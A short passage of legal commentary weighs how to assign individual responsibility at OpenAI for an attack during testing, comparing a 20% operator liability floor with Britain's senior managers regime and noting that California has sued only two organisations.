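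A 20% floor for the operator would be hard to apply here. The operator might be the engineer who started the test, the person on duty while it ran, or nobody. If the law required one, OpenAI could name a junior employee who had no say in which safeguards to turn off. A rule like Britain's senior managers regime would instead let a regulator ask whether the executive in charge of testing had taken reasonable steps to prevent the attack. California has sued only the two organisations, so even if it wins, the court may not have to decide which people at OpenAI were responsible.
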